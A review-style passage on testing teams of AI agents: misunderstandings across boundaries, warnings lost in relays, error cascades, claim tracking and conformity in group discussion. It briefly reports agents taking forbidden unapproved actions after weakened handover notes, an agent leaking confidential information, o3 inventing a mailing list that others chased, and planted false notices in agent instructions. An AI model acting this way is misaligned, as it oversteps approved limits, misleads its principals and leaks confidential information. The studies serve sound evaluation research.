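In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own files, tools and principal, and let agents communicate only through messages. Puzzles, by contrast, give the agents one goal and a small set of facts. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, such as legal work and contract negotiations, with recent models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They identified twenty types of failure in the logs and sorted them into four groups: finding partners and delegating work, keeping shared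 facts consistent, checking claims, and conduct towards principals.

Several types of misunderstanding involve missing common ground. Agents asked partners to analyse files that only the asking agent had. Some partners pointed this out, while others made assumptions and answered anyway. Agents also told readers that a document was "not provided" when they had never contacted the partner that had it. When an agent delegated a task, it could leave out a price ceiling or a requirement for approval.

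The researchers scored each run separately on what happened in the software, whether the final product was correct and how each agent behaved. In one dispute over a service failure, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent scored four out of ten for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure.

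Evaluators can check a claim such as "I have no access" against the software logs. They can also vary whether the task names the partner that holds a missing document. Agents contacted partners mostly when the task named them, so a test that always gives the name cannot show whether an agent would work out whom to ask.

The taxonomy shows which failures occur but does not estimate how often, as Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge. They relied on automated labels and had people check the most important ones. They also paired each company's models with particular agent software, so it is hard to separate the effects of the model from those of the software.

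### Test questions made from recorded failures

*ToMAS* turns past failures into questions about what a partner knew. Its researchers examined 242 records from the collection of Cemri and colleagues, all labelled as inter-agent misalignment. They kept a record if it met four conditions:

- A partner had an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge.
- Another agent acted without taking this into account.
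- The record contained enough evidence to identify a better action.
- The researchers could write a clear question and answer.

Only 39 records (16%) passed. Many of the others contained repetitive loops or conflicting software settings, with no particular belief for an agent to misjudge. This is further evidence that the misalignment label covers much more than misreading. The 39 are not a representative sample, since 36 came from the programming system MetaGPT.

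In one test item, a music-service agent needs an access token, but a supervisor agent is working with account passwords. The model under test sees the conversation up to the mistake and must state which credential the supervisor should provide. This tests whether the model can work out a partner's needs when asked about them, but not whether it would do so unprompted in the middle of a task.

The pilot's weakest part is its scoring, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. "Reserve the order for ward 3" and "Cancel the order for ward 3" score 0.83 out of 1, because five of their six words match. The pass mark on the final test was 0.4. An untrained small model passed 2 of 28 items, and the researchers note that both passes came from similar phrasing and did not show correct reasoning. A training run on the 39 items barely changed the model,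 so it is not evidence of whether such training helps.

### Altered instructions and messages

Engineers often test a system by breaking part of it on purpose. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to teams of agents, using fifteen faults. Some make an instruction vague, for example by changing "Sort by revenue descending" to "Organize the data appropriately". Others add contradictory requirements or remove words such as "likely" from an agent's output. The robustness score is the number of tasks a team solves with a fault, divided by the number it solves without one.

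With vague or contradictory instructions, MetaGPT kept at most 13.7% of its successes. Table-Critic, in which one agent checks another's answers, kept between 16.7% and 40.5%. Agents can score low even when they read the instructions correctly, because the instructions may leave out what they need. "Organize the data appropriately", for example, doesn't specify sorting by revenue. The logs are more useful than the score here because they show how agents handled the problem. Some guessed, some asked the user, some noticed the problem but had no way to ask, and some never noticed it.

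Jia and colleagues use three further rates to describe recovery. Suppose they inject a fault into 100 tasks. The agents react in 60, repair the fault in 45 of those and complete 30 of the 60 tasks. The occurrence rate is 60/100 = 60%, the local success rate is 45/60 = 75% and the final success rate is 30/60 = 50%. A gap between the local and final success rates means the repair often came too late to save the task.

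The occurrence rate is hard to interpret. It is supposed to count detected faults, and it reached 100% for vague instructions at the level of the models' reasoning. But the observed behaviours include failing to notice the vagueness, so 100% is very unlikely to mean that every agent detected it.

An agent can also score badly because it understood an instruction and followed it. In one test, researchers told Table-Critic's checking agent to trust another agent's output unconditionally, then corrupted that output. GPT-5 usually obeyed the instruction, and the system still solved 6.3% of the tasks it had previously solved. The weaker DeepSeek-V3 often challenged the output anyway, and the system still solved 70.6%.

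Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, altered, shortened, delayed or dropped messages between agents and compared each run with an unaltered one. Their main measure of damage counts only tasks that the agents solved in the unaltered run, which excludes tasks they could not do anyway. They also counted silent failures, in which work continued without any immediate sign of trouble. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by missing content were silent, compared with 26.3% of those caused by changed content and none of those in which the final handover of evidence never arrived.

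In one silent failure, a checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The team's final answer was still correct, and the run failed only because the task also required the evidence. Evaluators studying misreading should score the answer and the evidence separately.

### Relays and lost warnings

In a relay, each agent receives a text from the one before and passes on its own version. If each agent keeps a warning with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and nobody restores a lost warning, the warning survives five agents with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. For 95% of warnings to survive all five, each agent would have to keep about 99%.

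A relay test should measure every hop, because real relays can lose information at an uneven rate. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent briefs with twelve invented facts, such as deadlines and prohibitions, through six hops in five formats. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, while a small one with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%. With JSON, a structured format with fixed field names, the small model lost 20% of the facts at the first hop but less than five percentage points over the next five, ending with about 75%. Losing 20% at every hop would have left 26%.

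Zeng told the agents to pass on the complete brief, and results may differ without that instruction. Retention is also not the same as understanding, because an agent can copy a sentence accurately and still misapply it. When Zeng replaced a name in the message with a wrong one, the wrong name survived the remaining three hops in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format.

A test that counts only the facts agents pass on would miss the loss of expressed uncertainty. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) relayed texts through up to 100 steps and found that hedged language had a half-life of one step, while the facts it qualified often persisted.

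Earlier relay experiments produced more dramatic changes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated news stories into another language and back, up to 100 times. With Thai as the other language, a story about a lorry driver fined for losing a load of slabs became one about a small car that received compensation. Translation rewrites every word, so this is weak evidence about how current agents pass on short notes.

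*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) attributes most of the loss between successive agents to summaries of summaries. Writing each summary from the original record removed that loss. A relay test can include a run done this way to separate the effect of repeated summarising from other causes.

Sun and colleagues measured whether a warning remains binding when agents pass it on. A reviewing agent correctly found that an action lacked approval. Another model call then wrote a handover note, and an agent that couldn't see the original rules acted on it. When the note stated the restriction directly, the agent chose no forbidden actions. When the note deferred responsibility for the approval, the restriction was no longer binding in 76.7% of notes, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of runs. Compressing the note over several stages weakened the restriction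 in more notes (97.2%) but led to forbidden actions in fewer runs (31.9%).

The action alone would therefore be a poor measure of what the note had preserved. In another comparison, a prompt to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the notes still had defects. Restoring the full warning cut forbidden actions to zero and raised recognition of the restriction from 6.2% to 99.2%.

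Sun and colleagues told the acting agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it from acting. Many of its forbidden actions therefore came from reading a bad note correctly. The researchers also designed the writing conditions to make a weakened warning more likely, so their percentages do not estimate how often ordinary handovers weaken warnings.

### What to measure

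Five measures cover most of what these tests are meant to detect. Clarification questions need two rates, how often an agent asks when it should and how often it asks when it doesn't need to, because an agent that asks about everything would appear perfect on the first rate alone.

| Measure | Calculation | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referent | References for which the receiver picks the intended object ÷ references tested | With two candidates, guessing scores 50% |
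| Agreement on meaning | Restated details (action, object, amount, deadline) that match the sender's intention ÷ details tested | Similar wording can hide opposite meanings |
| Clarification questions | Ambiguous messages that prompt a question ÷ ambiguous messages, and the same rate for clear messages | One rate alone rewards always asking or never asking |
| Qualifiers retained | Doubts and conditions that keep their force ÷ those in the original | A condition may survive only as a remark |
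| Wrong actions | Runs with an action that the sender's meaning rules out ÷ runs | Missing facts or poor skill can also cause them |

Evaluators should score individual references as well as whole puzzles. An agent that identifies each of four symbols correctly 80% of the time, independently, gets all four right only 41% of the time. When agents restate messages, evaluators should record the action separately from the other details, since a restatement with the right ward, amount and deadline is still dangerous if the agent writes "cancel" where the sender meant "reserve".

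### Testing "Hold the order for ward 3"

To test B's reading of A's message, an evaluator needs two versions of A's context. In one, the ward wants the saline kept in reserve, and in the other it has withdrawn the order. A's message and B's context are the same in both. Because the wholesaler is open, the two readings lead to different actions, and the evaluator can tell from the order's status in the database which reading B took.

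If the two versions are equally common and B can't ask, a score of 50% says nothing against its skill as a reader. The other conditions show what would have helped:

| Condition | What changes | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wording | A writes "Keep in reserve until Friday" or "Cancel" | Fewer errors point to the wording |
| Full information | B also receives the ward's request | Remaining errors point to B's skill or to an ignored message |
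| No message | B has only its routine work | Cancellations here have another cause |
| Different history | B has spent the morning reserving orders, not cancelling them | A change in action shows that B's context fills the gap |
| Restatement | B states its intended action first | A correct restatement followed by a wrong action is not a misreading |
| Question allowed | B may write to A before acting | B should ask about "hold" but not about clear wording |
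| Relay | Another agent summarises A's clear message for B | An audit of the summary shows whether the meaning was lost before B read it |

Suppose that A means "reserve" in 100 runs of each condition, and that B cancels 62 orders after the original message ("hold"), 5 after clear wording, 4 with full information and 3 with no message. Clear wording therefore lowers the cancellation rate by 57 percentage points, and the few remaining cancellations probably have another cause. If A instead means "cancel", B should still cancel about 62 of 100 orders after "hold", because it receives the same text. An evaluator who ran only that version would report 62% accuracy, although B had no way of knowing what A meant.

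Now suppose that B may ask for clarification. If it asks in 70 of 100 runs with "hold" and in 65 of 100 with clear wording, it barely distinguishes an ambiguous message from a clear one. If it asked in only 5 of the runs with clear wording, that would be much better evidence that it had noticed the ambiguity. The 30 "hold" runs in which it acted without asking would then be the ones to examine.

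## How one agent's error spreads to others

In the hospital example, agents C and D understood B's cancellation notice correctly but then wrongly recorded that ward 3 had withdrawn its order. Testing whether they understood the notice would not catch this mistake.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two signs that an agent has adopted a claim. The first is that the agent's output states or implies the claim, as when agent C writes that ward 3 needs no saline this week. The second is that the output makes sense only if the claim is true, as when C plans a delivery route that skips the ward. If agent D writes "B reports a withdrawal, but the ward has not confirmed it", D mentions the claim without adopting it. A search for repeated words would miss C's route and wrongly count D's message as adoption.

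An error cascade occurs when one agent makes an error and other agents adopt it in turn. One happened in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. All four agents then searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Reid and colleagues point out that the agents took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. Using models from different companies did not prevent the cascade.

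### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues track one false claim in a team of agents, round by round. They write *s*ᵢ(*t*) for the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*. The coverage, *S*(*t*), is the average of these probabilities over all agents. If one agent in a team of four has certainly adopted the claim and the other three certainly have not, the coverage is 25%.

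An agent can hold the claim in the next round in two ways. The first is that it has already adopted the claim and keeps it. If *δ* is the recovery rate, the probability that an adopter drops the claim in a given round, the share retained is (1 − *δ*) × *s*ᵢ(*t*).

Otherwise, the agent may adopt the claim from an upstream partner, which is any agent whose messages it receives. Let *β* be the pass-on probability, the chance that one upstream adopter causes the agent to adopt the claim in one round. Partner *j* has adopted the claim with probability *s*ⱼ(*t*), so it fails to pass the claim on with probability 1 − *β* × *s*ⱼ(*t*). The model treats the partners' attempts as independent, so the probability that all of them fail is the product of these terms. The chance that at least one succeeds is

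*f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* × *s*ⱼ(*t*))

If each upstream agent that has adopted an error independently passes it on with probability 0.4, an agent with one such neighbor has a 40% chance of adopting the error. The chance rises to 1 − 0.6² = 64% with two and 1 − 0.6³ = 78% with three, so each additional adopter raises it by less than the one before.

Only an agent that does not already hold the claim can newly adopt it, so the full equation is

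*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) × *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × *f*ᵢ(*t*)

Suppose C has adopted the claim with probability 0.5, the recovery rate is 0.1 and two upstream partners have certainly adopted it. C's probability in the next round is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.77.

### When a small error grows

Early in a cascade all the probabilities are small, which allows two simplifications. Almost every agent can still adopt the claim, so the factor 1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*) is close to 1. It is also rare for two partners to succeed with the same agent in the same round, so the chance that at least one succeeds is close to the sum of the separate chances. For two partners with a 2% chance each, the exact figure is 3.96% and the sum is 4%. The equation then becomes

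*s*(*t* + 1) ≈ ((1 − *δ*)*I* + *βA*) *s*(*t*)

Here *s*(*t*) is the list of all the agents' probabilities, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged. *A* is the message graph written as a table, with a 1 wherever one agent receives another's messages and a 0 elsewhere. The spectral radius of *A*, written *ρ*(*A*), is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It measures how strongly the links multiply an error per round in the long run. The error grows if (1 − *δ*) + *βρ*(*A*) is greater than 1, or more simply if

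*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*

The spectral radius is *n* − 1 for a mesh of *n* agents and √(*n* − 1) for a star in which messages travel both ways, so for five agents it is 4 in the mesh and 2 in the star. If the pass-on probability is 0.1 and the recovery rate is 0.3, an error grows in the mesh, because 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 is more than 0.3, and dies out in the star, because 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 is less.

In a strictly one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so the spectral radius is zero and the growth condition can never hold, however readily the agents adopt errors. An error can still travel from the first agent to the last without multiplying. In the chain that Xie and colleagues used to fit the model, each of the five agents writes only to the next, and the error reached 92% coverage. The full equation can describe such spread, but the growth condition does not detect it and would be a dangerous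 safety check for a chain.

Xie and colleagues report that the full equation closely matched the spread they observed in chains, stars and meshes. This is weak evidence for the model because the fit had two adjustable parameters and only four points per curve. It also gave every agent the same starting probability, although the error had started with one agent. The "error" was a random codeword, counted whenever an agent repeated it, so the runs measured copying rather than adoption as the paper defines it.

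### More partners and more links

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent's chance of adopting an error follows an S-shaped curve. As more upstream agents adopt the error, the chance rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. If attempts to pass on the error were independent, the first upstream adopter would always add the most to that chance. Because the curve starts slowly, a test with a single upstream adopter could make a team look safer than it is. The chance also depended on how plausible the claim was, how reliable its source seemed, the agent's role and its existing beliefs. Giving an agent a simple prior belief could move it anywhere from readily accepting the claim to never accepting it. A single pass-on probability for a whole team therefore averages over very different cases.

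An error can also spread to more agents when the agent it starts with has more links. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, use a related model that separates receiving a claim, adopting it and correcting it. They tested six copies of grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks, with an error starting at one agent. A third of the partners that received the error adopted it, whether the starting agent had two, four or five partners, so the average number of new adopters rose from 0.67 to 1.33 and 1.67.

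Links also help agents catch errors, because an agent with more links can compare more answers. Niu and colleagues work through a case with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, independently of one another. An agent that takes a majority vote needs 16 partners to be right 90% of the time. Suppose a third of exposures to an error lead to adoption, and an agent that adopts the error exposes each partner to it 0.12 times on average before someone corrects that agent. Each adopter then produces 16 × 0.12 × ⅓ = 0.64 new adopters, and the error dies out. With 30 partners the figure is 1.2, and the error spreads. If two thirds of exposures lead to adoption, even 16 partners give 1.28, so no network in the model can both reach 90% accuracy and keep the error from spreading.

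This trade-off depends on each new link adding more communication. If the total attention each agent receives from its partners is fixed, a new link weakens the existing ones, and the density of links no longer affects whether a new error starts to grow. The calculation also assumes that agents answer independently, but agents built on the same model often make the same mistakes, so real teams may gain less accuracy from extra partners.

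### An error planted in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested how far an error spreads in working systems by planting the same one in teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They wrote it into the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work, then counted the agents that repeated or relied on it, excluding any that rejected it.

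| Framework | Topology | Agents | Average final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

In teams arranged as a chain, the error spread one agent at a time. In star-shaped teams, it spread to the workers once the central agent had adopted it, and in mesh teams it reached every agent within three steps. The teams included agents assigned to review the work, but they did not reliably stop the error.

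In both star networks, an error planted in the central agent reached 100%, but one planted in a worker reached only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. If the worker figures are average shares of agents, they are below 25%, the share that one agent makes up in a team of four. So in many runs, even the worker with the planted error may not have used it, perhaps because the central agent never gave that worker a task.

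Where the error was written matters at least as much. Models are trained to follow their standing instructions, so the first agent had a strong reason to accept the notice. When the researchers instead put a plain false claim in an ordinary message, it reached the final product in few or no runs in most settings, but in 46.7% of MetaGPT's runs on mathematics problems. The 100% figures therefore describe what happens once an influential agent is committed to an error, not how often an ordinary error spreads through a team.

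Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. When they intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 of a run, the agents had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of work containing the error, respectively, so later corrections had more to repair. But this count would rise with delay even if every correction worked perfectly, so it does not show that late corrections fail more often.

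### Measuring the response of each agent

The planted-error test shows how far an error got but not how each agent changed it. One agent may weaken an error that the next makes worse, and the final result would show neither change. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a method that measures how each agent changes an error and uses those measurements to predict the effect on the whole team. The MAS-FIRE robustness score, by contrast, counts only the tasks that a team still solves.

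REPA starts from pairs of runs, one with a planted error and one without. A judge model compares the two runs at each agent's input and output and scores the difference from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error: false facts, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance to the task.

Yu and colleagues use many such pairs to fit two sets of weights for each agent. The first, the input-assembly map, predicts how much the agent's input changes when the original error or a partner's output changes. The second, the response map, predicts how much the agent's output changes when its input changes. A response weight of 0.5 means the output changes half as much as the input. The response map can also link different kinds of error, since a false fact in the input may lead to invented content in the output.

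The method then combines the maps along the routes that messages took. Suppose an error changes A's input by 0.8, and every agent in the team has a response weight of 0.5, so its output changes by half as much as its input. A's output changes by 0.4. B and C each take in A's output in full, so their outputs change by 0.2. D gives each of their messages a weight of 0.6, so its input changes by 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24 and its output by 0.12. If D had also received the original error directly and in full, its output would have changed by a further 0.4, more than three times the change that came through B and C.

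In matrix form, the predicted change in the final output is

*C*(*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ)*MB* × (change at the source)

*B* describes where the error enters, and *M* holds the agents' response maps. *W* carries changes from one agent's output to the next agent's, and *C* picks out the final answer. *L* is the number of links in the longest route, so the sum covers every route. When agents write back and forth, each turn counts as a separate step. The sum is therefore always finite, including for a one-way chain.

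Yu and colleagues tested six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a debate and a mesh, with three Qwen models. The tasks came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. When all agents that read the shared task material received a false fact, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The drop also depended on the arrangement. With Qwen2.5-14B, giving all those agents the false fact reduced accuracy from an error-free 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a team with feedback rounds.

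REPA ranked the test conditions well. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the measured spread, where 1 means a perfect ordering. A direct method, which predicted the final change from the original error without following the agents in between, averaged 0.47. REPA was much less successful at predicting amounts, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct method. On questions about photosynthesis, its average error was 0.39, although its rank correlation was 0.82. An engineer could use REPA to decide which of two designs is more vulnerable, but not to forecast the amount of damage.

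The judge model's prompt for these predictions also included information about the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence, so the scoring was not fully blind. A later audit of the judge used a different procedure. All the agents ran on Qwen models, so the results may not carry over to other model families.

REPA can also help identify and repair failed agents. In one test, Yu and colleagues disabled an agent and then tried to identify it. Picking the agent with the largest local change was correct 43% of the time. Allowing for changes inherited from upstream raised this to 77% and cut false alarms from 23% to 5%. In another test, disabling agents lowered accuracy from 32% to 17%, and restoring the instructions of the one agent the method picked raised it to 31%.

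### Why the two studies look so different

The planted notice spread through nearly every team, while a false fact given to one agent lowered accuracy by only a few points. Part of the difference is that Xie and colleagues counted agents that adopted the error, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers. A team that repeated an outdated notice about a data source in every message but still calculated the right result would have 100% coverage and no loss of accuracy.

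The errors also started from different positions. Xie and colleagues put their notice in the instructions of the agent that all the others depended on. In REPA's single-agent condition, the error entered through one agent's input, and other agents could still receive the unaltered question and documents. Xie and colleagues also saw much less spread when they planted the notice in a worker or put a false claim in an ordinary message. A study by Barrak, cited by Reid and colleagues, fits this pattern. In a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

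A third difference is whether the agents could notice the error. Models learn many public facts in training, and HotpotQA also supplies documents. But a model can't learn from training whether a company moved its data last month or whether ward 3 withdrew an order. Errors about such local facts may therefore spread further, though neither study tested this directly.

Each agent that read the shared material had the error from the start, as it would if a team worked from a faulty document, so REPA's fall of 16 to 27 points does not measure spread between agents. This is a serious weakness, but cutting links between agents would not fix it. To measure how much each factor contributes, researchers could place the same false claim in the instructions, in a message and in a shared document, and record adoption and final accuracy in every run.

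### Chains that reduce errors

Agents can also remove errors that nobody planted. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from DNA to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. To measure hallucination, which is content that a model produces without factual support, the researchers split every answer into single claims, scored each from 0 to 1 for lack of support and averaged the scores.

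The scores along a chain, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, form its trajectory. The step-wise change compares neighbouring agents:

(*h*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ₋₁) / *h*ᵢ₋₁

The amplification factor is the last hallucination score in a chain divided by the first, so a factor below 1 means the chain reduced hallucination overall. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.64. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

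Some of the improvement comes from changing the model, not from revising the answer. In the reported averages, GPT-5.3 answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so the model with the lowest hallucination score always answered last. In a further test that varied the order, chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 or 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338. GPT-5.3 had averaged about 0.418 when it answered first, so seeing two earlier answers seems to have lowered its score by 0.08 or 0.09, a real gain but well short of 0.15.

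Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between neighbouring agents to find out what happened to them:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The hallucination remained | 21.3% |
| The hallucination became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The hallucination became stronger | 7.3% |
| The next agent damaged or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
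| The claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

The deletions help explain how hallucination and accuracy could both fall. An agent can lower its hallucination score by leaving out anything doubtful, including correct details. The table has no row for true claims that survived, so its percentages cannot cover everything in the answers. They still show that an amplification factor is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also checks which true claims were lost. A single agent scored 0.792 on the same accuracy measure, slightly above the three-agent chain.

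### Tracking claims to their source

An agent that receives "Ward 3 withdrew its order" cannot tell from the words whether the ward reported this or another agent inferred it. Claim-tracking attaches a record of which it was to the claim and passes both on.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a simple case of error spreading between agents, using five small open models. They took claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted and sent each through a chain of five agents. In the plain version, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the tracked version, each agent also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history.

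When the same model ran all five agents, 62.7% of claims kept their meaning to the end of the plain chain, compared with 97.0% in the tracked chain. In the plain chain, 31.1% of statements added unsupported detail, compared with 2.1% in the tracked one. When five different models ran the plain chain, only 31.3% of claims kept their meaning. Much of that loss came when the fourth model took over, and the models always ran in the same order, so the result does not show that mixing models is harmful in general.

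The plain chain may have looked worse than usual because the instructions required a "verified summary" from every agent, although no agent had anything to verify the claim with. More importantly, passing a claim on intact does not make it truer. Tracking lets a later agent see the label "unsupported" and decide not to rely on the claim, but Cao and Dou did not test whether agents do so. At each stage, the agents reproduced the whole record correctly in 84% to 94% of cases. If failures at different stages were independent, only about 60% of claims would pass all five stages with the record intact.

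Xie and colleagues go further and let the tracking software block claims. The software splits every message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It forwards claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the evidence against them. For other claims, the operator chooses one of three settings. The fastest forwards them marked as unverified, the strictest checks them all against outside evidence, and the middle one checks only those from influential agents.

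Plain false messages did the most damage in MetaGPT, where they reached the final product in 21% of runs without the software and in 0% to 4% with it, depending on the setting. Averaged over all tests, including many with more persuasive false messages, the fastest setting kept the error out of the final product in 89% of runs and the strictest in 94%. Some results were weaker, such as those for one kind of message in LangGraph, where the fastest setting kept the error out in only 58% of runs. The strictest setting used about 57,600 tokens per successful run, compared with about 21,200 for the fastest.

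Blocking claims was essential. When the software checked claims but could not block them, only 3.1% of final products were free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any protection. This casts doubt on whether labels alone, as in the design by Cao and Dou, would stop agents from adopting a claim.

In the spread model for a four-agent star, the software's fastest setting lowered the fitted pass-on probability from 0.42 to 0.07, and final coverage fell from 80% to 18%. The condition for growth still held, so the model predicted an increase, because 0.07 × √3 ≈ 0.12 is greater than the fitted recovery rate of zero. But growth of 12% per round is too slow for an error to take over a team in a short run, so for real tasks the speed of growth can matter more than whether the condition holds.

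All of this depends on the record being right. If the software had confirmed B's notice that the order was withdrawn, it would have treated the wholesaler's correct message, "Ward 3 asked to reserve this order", as a contradiction and sent it back. The record therefore needs a way to reopen confirmed claims. Reid and colleagues recommend saving earlier versions of the work, so that a team can return to one from before the error, and checking the final output against the user's original request.

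A tracker must also check whether a cited source supports the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through agent systems, warns that current systems often take the presence of a citation to mean that the source is relevant or that it supports the claim. C's note "confirmed by D" cites a source, but D had no evidence from the ward. The survey also considers tracing claims through changes of wording an unsolved problem. If C shortens the notice to "no stop at ward 3 on Friday", the tracker must recognise that this plan is still based on B's mistake.

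## How discussion can settle a group on a wrong answer

When a group of agents agrees on a wrong answer, each may have made the same mistake alone, or they may have persuaded one another during discussion. The final messages look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Agents that were wrong from the start need better evidence or a partner with different weaknesses, while agents that misled one another might have done better to vote before they talked.

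### Wrong alike, or wrong through one another

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, a majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. If all five always make the same errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single agent, and the chance that all five are wrong together rises from 0.2% to 30%.

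Agents can lose much of this advantage even without communicating if they tend to get the same questions wrong, as copies of one model are likely to. Suppose each agent is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions but only 10% of the time on the rest, which tend to mislead the model. Each agent still averages 70%, but the majority now gets 99.1% of the ordinary questions and 0.9% of the misleading ones right, or 74.6% overall.

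Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, express the loss as a number of effective independent voters. For three agents it is

3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' being right. Three agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 voters. The researchers had three copies of a small open model discuss questions on which they had first disagreed. After twelve rounds, the three counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 voters, depending on the model, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.9. Copies that reconsidered their answers for twelve rounds without seeing one another's still counted as 1.70 to 2.10. The copies shared some errors anyway, and discussion removed most of the independence they had left.

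Agents' answers are also highly correlated when all the agents become right, so a high correlation is not always bad. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the answers moved toward the correct answer or away from it.

### Counting changes of answer

In the basic test, the evaluator records each agent's solo answer, lets the agents talk and records their answers again. The evaluator then counts changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and compares the final majority answer with the majority of the solo answers. If five agents answer 100 questions, and discussion turns 40 of their 500 answers from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, average accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. But the group's decisions may be no better, because a correction changes the group's decision only if it changes which answer has the majority.

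Agents also change their answers when they are just asked to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five copies of GPT-4o and 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy answered the questions again under three separate conditions. The copies changed 37% of their answers when they saw nothing from their peers, 47% when they saw their peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. Counting every change after a discussion as peer influence would therefore greatly exaggerate that influence.

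Conformity means giving up one's own answer for a peer's. Of the 3,277 answers that agents kept when they reconsidered alone, they switched 960 (29%) to a peer's answer when they saw their peers' answers. Conformity is not in itself a failure, since 349 of these switches went from wrong to right, while 295 went from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

Agents' individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.2% after solo reconsideration and 45.9% after a full exchange of reasoning. But across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. The exchange led to a correct majority on 107 questions where solo reconsideration led to a wrong one, and the reverse happened on another 107. The exchange also used 57% more tokens.

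### What 3,211 failed discussions had in common

Pitre and colleagues examined failed discussions to find out what went wrong. They ran 7,300 tasks in finance, medicine, ethics, coding and general knowledge, usually with teams of three, five or seven open-weight models. In most tasks, each agent first answered alone, then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence over up to five rounds. Language models labelled the errors in the 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

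For comparison, the researchers labelled 500 discussions that ended right. Leaving out coding, the shares of discussions with each type of error were:

| Type of error | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 8% | 60% |
| Any failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

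Pitre and colleagues conclude that groups fail because they do not recover from mistakes, rather than because they make more of them. Their headline figure is that 94.9% of the 3,211 failed discussions included a failure to recover. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because a discussion that ends on a wrong answer has by definition not recovered.

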